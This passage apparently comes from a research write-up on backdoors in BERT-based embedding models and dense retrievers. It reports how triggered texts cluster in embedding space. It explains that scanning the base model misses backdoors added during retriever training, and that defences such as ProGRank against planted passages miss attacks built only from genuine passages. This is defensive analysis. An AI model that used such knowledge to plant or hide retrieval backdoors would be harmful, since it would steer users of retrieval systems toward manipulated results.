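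The backdoors in these tests had an extreme effect on the embeddings. In one backdoored BERT model, triggered texts had an average cosine similarity of 0.99 to one another and 0.08 to clean texts. In a clean model, these averages were 0.65 and 0.97. A retriever backdoor might show this pattern much more weakly or not at all, because it doesn't need to cluster triggered queries so tightly.

A defender who trains their own retriever could still scan the language model before using it. That scan would not reveal a backdoor added during retrieval training, which is when Xu and colleagues added theirs.

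Defences designed for dense retrievers may address a different threat. *ProGRank* (2026) changes the ranking so that fewer planted passages reach the top results. In the attacks of Xu and colleagues, every passage in the corpus is genuine, so the results contain no planted passages even when the passage about Pavia Cathedral ranks first for every question.
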